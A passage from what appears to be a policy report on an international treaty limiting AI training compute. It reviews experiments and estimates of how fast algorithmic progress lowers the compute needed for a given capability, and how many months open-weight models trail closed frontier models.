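The exemption would be riskier in a treaty. As WilmerHale describes it, the exemption did not require the published model to be American, so a foreign developer could have loosened US controls by publishing a large enough model. In a treaty with the same exemption, a non-participant could raise the coalition's limit in the same way.

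An agreement that doesn't cover publication leaves a large gap for dangers that depend on an absolute level of capability, because a member's own developers could also publish a model. The Framework left this gap. Its security guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing a model. The Trump administration's later framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models also left out open-weight models at first, though Mitchell reported in August 2026 that officials were considering including them.

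## What training experiments show about the source of the savings

How quickly a coalition would have to lower an absolute threshold depends on how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. Records of past models give a rate, but they mix better methods with bigger budgets and better data. To separate these, researchers train small models themselves, change one thing at a time, and count the compute each version needs to reach the same error on unseen text. The saving is the compute-equivalent gain:

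gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

### Taking a modern model apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped its modern parts one at a time for older ones, and retrained it.

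Most swaps made little difference. The modern method of encoding each word's position in the text gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer formula for each artificial neuron's output gave 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments made to the model during training changed the result by less than 5 percent. One of the largest gains, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

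The gains also overlap. Multiplying four of them together predicts that a model without those improvements would need about 3.5 times the compute of a modern one, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the old-style model needed only 1.33 times as much. Their explanation is that old parts work better with each other than with new ones, as a Model T engine works better in a Model T than in a modern car. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore overstate progress.

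Everything the team tested at this size, including the switch to the Transformer, came to less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for data and for methods they hadn't tested brought the total to about 60-fold, which left a gap of more than 350-fold.

### Two changes that save more in larger runs

The researchers closed most of the gap by repeating the comparison at different scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, read text one token at a time and compress it into a fixed amount of memory, while Transformers can compare each token directly with earlier ones. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

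A method is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the size of the training run. Here compute rose thirtyfold and the gain rose about fourfold. If this trend continued, each further tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 2.6, and the gain would pass 10,000 before 10^23 FLOP. The team's calculation, which fits whole curves and includes other methods, gives a total gain of 21,400 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

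The second scale-dependent change is to the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. A developer who followed the older advice moved further from the best balance as its compute grew, so correcting the mistake saved more in larger runs.

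The total of 21,400 breaks down roughly as follows:

846 (LSTM to Transformer) × 10 (better balance) × 2.5 (everything else)

Gundlach's team puts the share of the first two factors at 91 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

Such a gain can grow without any new invention. If a developer keeps using the same modern methods and only trains larger models each year, its efficiency improves by 63 percent a year measured against an LSTM, but does not improve measured against an ordinary Transformer. Part of a fast headline rate may therefore reflect growing budgets, and a non-participant whose budget stays the same would not get that part of the improvement.

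The conclusion's weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the training runs ranged from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and for LSTMs stopped below 10^17, so the result at 10^23 extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. The dependence on scale might change over that range. No one has tuned LSTMs for large runs as carefully as Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

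Published results provide a partial check on the extrapolation in the middle of the range. At the scale of 2017's leading models, the curves imply a 91-fold gain for the Transformer, while estimates from published results range from 20-fold to 60-fold. The extrapolation is about the right order of magnitude there but seems too high.

A revision of the paper raised the measured gains slightly, to 7.9 and 29, but halved the extrapolated total for 2012 to 2023, from 6,930 to 3,360. Under other assumptions, that total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for the claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than for any particular figure for the largest models.

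### Methods that help at any scale

Sanderson and colleagues sorted seven well-known methods by whether they need large amounts of compute to be useful. They estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested five of them on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each test measured how many training steps a modified model needed to match the error of an unmodified one.

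| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | needs scale | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses part of the network for each token) | needs scale | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | needs scale | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
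| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | needs scale | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (steadies the numbers in the network) | any scale | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (mark word order) | any scale | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data around the chip) | any scale | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | any scale | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two methods tested from the "needs scale" group made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about even. Doing better in the larger model is what the label predicts, but the methods did not yet improve that model. The "any scale" methods helped both models, but their combined gain fell by almost half in the larger one, which does not fit their label well. The tests covered only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, so they cannot show whether the gain would keep shrinking in larger models.

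The published estimates are rough too. The 11-fold estimate for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways, including the chips they were trained on. Gundlach's team estimated that the same method gives a gain of no more than twofold.

Counting operations also misses some useful savings. FlashAttention barely changes the number of training steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. For a developer short of chips, that is about as useful as having 50% more chips.

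Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that methods that need large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far.

### Retraining GPT-2 as fast as possible

Public contests are another kind of experiment, in which many people try to make the same training run cheaper. In the best-known one, entrants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, as a geometric average. The target comes from a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019.

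The first record, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. By June, an AI system built by the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to more than sixfold a year, but the contest began well behind the state of the art, and most of the early records brought a 2019 recipe up to date. METR traced the source of each idea and found that methods entrants imported from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, methods they adapted by 3.0, and methods they invented for the contest by only 1.6.

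In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach therefore measured progress from GPT-2's original training in 2019 to 2026. With data and model size held fixed, the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year. The scaling experiments imply almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for runs of about 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and the two methods disagree for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover. The experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold over that period, while the contest implies 6.77-fold.

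Some of the contest's savings carry over to larger models. Jordan (2024), who runs the contest, reports on its home page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, that the methods of October 2024 cut the cost of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from $576 to $233, a factor of 2.5. The same methods had by then saved a factor of about 3.5 on the small model. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at scale. But the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models, later used Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that entrants had invented for the contest with only eight chips.

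A second contest, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, allows more freedom. It ranks entrants by how quickly they can train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 model's average score on 22 tests, again using eight H100s. OpenAI spent about $43,000 and seven days training the original. By January 2026, the contest's organiser, Andrej Karpathy, could beat that score in 3.04 hours for $73, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The cost had therefore fallen 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. By Gundlach's estimate, cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten. That leaves a factor of about 60, or 1.8-fold a year over seven years, for better methods, data and use of the chips.

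### What a developer with few chips gains

The experiments allow a rough estimate of small developers' disadvantage. A hundredfold cut in the compute needed for a given result takes ten years at the 1.58-fold annual rate for small runs, and about six years at the rate of a little over twofold that the experiments imply for the leading models of 2023.

This is more reassuring about academic groups and individuals than about states. The "leading models" in these calculations follow a trend line through many notable models, and that line reaches only 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is five times higher. A non-participant that could train just below that ceiling would already be at a scale where the Transformer and a good balance of data yield most of the gains described above.

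US export controls had limited the Chinese developer DeepSeek to weaker chips, yet the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 used only 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 3,900 chips running for 30 days. Llama 3.1 405B used 31 million chip-hours and performs no better. The methods that helped DeepSeek most need scale, according to Josephson, and a few thousand chips provided enough.

A small developer may find it harder to discover new methods of this kind than to use them. The Transformer's advantage at 10^15 FLOP was only about sixfold, and a method that worsens performance in small runs might never be tried in a large one. Gundlach's team infers that limits on compute could slow the discovery of efficient methods as well as their use. Slower discovery would help a coalition whose agreement stopped the largest runs everywhere.

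The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that the obstacle is so serious. Davidson argues that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most outsiders have. That puts individuals at a disadvantage, but a state could probably obtain a few hundred chips. And once someone publishes a method, as Google did with the Transformer, others don't have to discover it themselves.

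The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of better data. Gundlach's team trained on one standard collection of web text throughout, and the rules of the first GPT-2 contest fix the data. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the savings across the field. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and some now train on the outputs of stronger models.

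Savings from data may not favour large developers as savings from design do. When Karpathy retrained GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection, the largest version needed a quarter to a third of the original amount of text and the smallest about a tenth. Gundlach warns that OpenAI had wasted data by repeating the same text many times, and that FineWeb-Edu may happen to suit the test used for the comparison. Better text alone might give a two- to fourfold saving. Even so, a non-participant that can download a good collection gets that saving without extra chips.

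The experiments also cover only pre-training, so they leave out the later training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, this later training improves models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Ho notes that developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage to establish a reliable trend. A non-participant that starts from an open-weight model may have to pay only for this later training.

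## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen

Released models, unlike the training experiments, reflect better data and later training. Analysts can use these models' release dates, training compute and performance to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. But many developers no longer publish their compute, so these estimates are much less certain than they look.

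### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published an early estimate based on how much compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a leading model from 2012. Dario Amodei, whose team did the work, later said the compute needed fell about 1.68-fold a year, in a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. At that rate, it halves about every 16 months.

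Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later found faster progress on images. Their halving time was 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months, as Tadepalli reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). To convert a halving time into a yearly rate:

yearly fall = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

Nine months is therefore a 2.5-fold fall each year, and the interval runs from 1.4-fold to eightfold.

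The usual figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which most people round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the study's result as roughly two- to sixfold a year. Gundlach's team set out to explain Ho's estimate.

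Ho's team fitted a formula for a model's error, L:

L = E + A ÷ (q_N × N)^α + B ÷ (q_D × D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. The two q terms measure how efficiently newer models use each parameter and each token. The team assumed both grow at a steady rate over time. The faster they grow, the less compute a later model needs to reach the same error.

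This assumption implies that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that differences in methods could bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with better methods train on less data, because they can produce a leading model without more, extra data will appear to help very little, and the fitted formula will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the formula will attribute too little to the passage of time. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could appear as 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

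Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the benefit of extra data, at about 0.37, while Ho's team got about 0.04. If the experimental figure is right, the study overstated the rate ninefold, and the true halving time is over six years. Whitfill calls this calculation a first pass, and Ho's team attributed the difference in β to the size of the models in its data. The full correction is probably too large, since it implies progress of only 1.1-fold a year, well below the 1.6-fold that Gundlach's team found even for small training runs. But Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating. With updated data, the study's own interval has also widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

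### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

A simpler method needs no formula for error. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score on the index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

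| Score reached | Record-setting models | Months from first to last | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 6-fold |

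The median reduction is 16-fold a year. Scher also took a weighted mean, giving no weight to the last three lines and less to the first two, and got 57-fold, which the title rounds to "60×". Without the line at a score of 45, the weighted mean falls to about 25-fold.

Trend lines this short can have absurdly steep slopes. In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. The gap was just the result of the two companies choosing to use different amounts of compute.

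As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it, and used about an eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall nearly 50-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, which offsets some of the saving when the model is used. Scher estimated that running it through the index cost about $38, against $3.40 for the older model.

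### Objections to the sixtyfold figure

One critic of Scher's post thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress but that this method was unreliable. Using only the compute figures that Epoch AI is most confident about gives slopes from 1.2-fold to 19,400-fold a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number, but noted that even the low results were mostly above threefold.

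The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had started some of the lines too high. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim, though the size of that drop suggests that the median is the better summary.

Another objection is that newer models' scores on the index may overstate their abilities, because developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. Scher accepted both problems as important limitations. The critic also argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of cost, because newer models use much more compute when they run. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because running a model is usually cheap. In one study, using models to develop a working cyberattack cost about $24 per success.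 The critic replied that running costs still matter for the hardest tasks that today's models can do.

Missing data is harder to correct for. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out for lack of a good compute figure. Including it would have made the line at that score less steep, but the critic expected such omissions usually to understate progress. Neither could settle this without figures that the companies keep private.

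Scher's own forecast for the following year was lower than the weighted mean: 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Two forecasts that nobody can score

Scher turned this into a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and the critic each predicted how much compute the cheapest model to score 65 would need a year later:

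| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 percent interval (FLOP) | Fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| The critic | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold |

The two disagreed about method but expected similar results. The critic added that even a correct forecast would overstate progress, for the reasons above.

The date has passed, but the index has changed. Artificial Analysis dropped three of the original tests in version 4.0, VentureBeat reported, and scores were much lower. In August 2026 the best model scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so on that scale no model had reached 65 at any cost. The current version uses a new set of nine tests.

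Epoch AI's capabilities index might serve as the scale instead. Epoch's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives that model a score of 144, so one could look for the model that reached 144 by the deadline with the least training compute. That would still require reliable compute figures for small, efficient models. Qwen 3.8 27B is a promising candidate. Willison noted in August 2026 that it scored within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, about 60 times as many.

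But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 27-billion-parameter model would pass the critic's figure of 3 × 10^23 FLOP after about 1.9 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. If it used as many for the newer model, the total would be 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, above both intervals. Without the actual token count, the model isn't evidence for or against either forecast.

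### Putting many tests on one scale

Any single test stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that test, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place models on a common scale even if they never took the same one.

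To estimate efficiency, they then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability, C, rises for each unit increase in log F, where F is compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with log F lower by Δb ÷ k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). With the reported averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this factor is exp(1.77), or about six, per year.

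The least reliable part of the estimate is k. To separate compute from methods, the team needed families of models that differed in size but were trained the same way. It found only three, all from Meta, with four models each. The first Llama family implies progress of fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is roughly 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year.

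The sixfold rate describes the most capable models of each date. For the models that got the most out of their compute, Ho and colleagues found ninefold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. They also fitted lines through the models that used the least compute for their capability, as Scher did, and got a median of about tenfold, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. They considered this method less reliable and put it in an appendix. Scher objected that this method uses more models than the main analysis, whose most important number is based on twelve. Both criticisms are fair, but the two methods' central estimates are within a factor of three.

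### Ho's best guess and a lower pooled estimate

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed these estimates and concluded that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This counts all training compute, including the later training that most of the studies barely capture. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy, but finds it unlikely that several methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. The agreement is weaker than it appears, because most of the studies use Epoch AI's compute figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gives some further support, since it took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between compute and scores on that test to estimate a two- to fivefold fall each year.

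In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates into a much lower rate of 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He was studying whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That measure suits his question but is weak evidence about the cost of training. The other half is split equally among the studies by Erdil and by Ho described above, which used older models, and the part of Gundlach's result that does not depend on scale.

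Those three alone average just under twofold a year. But a state training models near 10^24 FLOP would also benefit from methods that depend on scale and from recent improvements in data and post-training, so the pooled figure is probably too low for it.

### How much of the saving comes from better data

None of these studies can cleanly separate better methods from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026 by someone who has never trained a language model, attempts a rough split. It estimates that improvements in the core learning method, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. It also guesses how much each factor contributed to the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold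 from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from faster use of the chips, and eightfold from better data.

Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they cut it 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The learning methods alone would cut it 1.3-fold a year. The essay suggests that better data mostly improves scores on tests and practical tasks, rather than error on unseen text. That may be one reason studies based on tests find faster progress than the older ones based on error.

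Good data can be expensive. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, earned more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and related costs. A non-participant that cannot pay for expert-written data would not get the full reduction in compute, even if it knew every method the leaders use.

Distillation can avoid this cost. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, using about 3 percent of the training compute. Studies normally count only the smaller model's compute, so they would record this as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though someone had to train the larger model first. Ho is not sure that data and distillation explain all of the gains, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

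### Catching up with a model and going beyond it

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is how quickly better methods would improve the most advanced models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because both the original model and the later models that match it with less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing how well methods from 2012, for example, would have worked with far more compute than anyone used then.

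Catch-up progress may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can distill existing models and know from the leader's success that a capability is possible and worth pursuing. A non-participant trying to match a model the coalition has already built has both advantages, so catch-up progress is the right measure of how soon it will succeed.

This changes if the coalition halts before anyone reaches a dangerous capability. Non-participants could then quickly catch up with the coalition's best permitted models by distilling them. But Ho points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without making higher ones possible. To go further, non-participants would have to do what the leaders do now, with fewer chips and less money for data. The compute they need would probably fall at a rate closer to that at the frontier.

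The studies that focus on pre-training or leave out distilled models are the best available guide to that slower rate, though none measures it directly. Most of their estimates fall between 2.5-fold and 6-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* belongs with these studies and, according to Ho, puts progress at about threefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central yearly fall | Range |
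|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
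| Scher, measured | cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, forecast | catch-up progress over the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | all training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | pooled, half of it running costs | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold a year runs from the 2024 study's central estimate to Scher's weighted mean. The upper end relies too much on one steep line to be used for planning, and the lower end does not account for the possibility that selection bias has inflated the estimates. This report will therefore use Ho's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year to calculate how long a small coalition would stay adequate. The central rate will be tenfold a year for a capability that some model already has and threefold for one that no model has reached.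 The compute needed would fall a hundredfold in two years at the tenfold rate and in just over four at the threefold rate. Across the whole interval, that fall could take from 14 months to more than six and a half years.

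## How far behind the leaders other developers are in practice

If the compute needed to match an existing capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should catch up after a year. Chinese developers are roughly in that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet most published estimates of the capability lag are between three and seven months.

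These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can test both. They measure the time between a company first offering access to a capability and anyone being able to download a model that has it. This isn't exactly the lag of a state outside the coalition, because the best open-weight models come from China, which many proposals would bring into the coalition, and some come from the United States. But a state outside the coalition can run a downloaded model without training one, so as long as developers keep publishing their models, the open-weight lag is about the longest it has to wait.

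### How analysts measure the gap

For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

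Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. Such a lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

Epoch AI averages the lag over longer periods. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had been about three months behind on average since January 2023, and in May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months. This is not good evidence that the gap had widened, because four months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and the first estimate averages over levels of capability while the second averages over days. Both estimates count a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the 2026 average rises to six months.

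Other measurements cover particular abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on an index of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models small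 enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500.

| Estimate | What it covers | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general index, average | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 (range 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | general index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 if ties don't count) |
| Raschka | general index, best Chinese model | December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | general index, best American model | December 2026 | 6 |
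| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all tests | June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Barry | hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | models that run on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 |

Epoch AI had not updated the gaming-card figure by late October 2026. The lag seems not to have grown much, since the small Qwen model came within a point of a DeepSeek model 60 times its size. But the figure is about running a model, which someone must first train, usually on a large cluster.

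The gap has varied widely around these averages. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how it was done. On tests chosen to suit each period, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which started the current period of models that carry out long tasks on a computer, and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but there have been only three cycles, and they chose the starting model of each by judgement.

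The cycles also make it risky to assume that a past lag will hold for a new capability. Researchers can measure a lag only after someone has caught up. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026.

A model several months behind the leaders can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

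### Why the real gap is probably wider

Most of these estimates rely on public tests, where tuning and leaked questions can inflate scores. Private tests, whose questions stay secret, show a larger gap. Across 17 tests in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. At the midpoints of those ranges, the public tests understated the gap by nearly half. The gap was measured as the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score on a test, such as 40 or 45 percent.

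Some of that difference may come from flaws in the testing. Private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private test, which may have raised its scores.

CAISI avoided the first problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and found the same pattern. On a public bug-fixing test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent, against 81 for GPT-5.5 and 87 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42, against 78 for GPT-5.5 and 61 for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

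The leaders also have their models for some time before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released a model of that class to the public. Followers also take time to release their models, so only part of this delay adds to the lag. But if private tests are the better guide, and the leaders hold their models back a few months longer than followers do, the real lag is close to the year expected from a tenfold difference in compute.

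### How followers catch up

A follower can copy the leaders' methods by reading published papers, talking to people at other companies, piecing together public hints and hiring staff who bring knowledge with them. Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap in compute, because the leaders also read DeepSeek's papers and hire from smaller companies and universities. Even a follower that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so despite copying, they evidently still have to find out what works.

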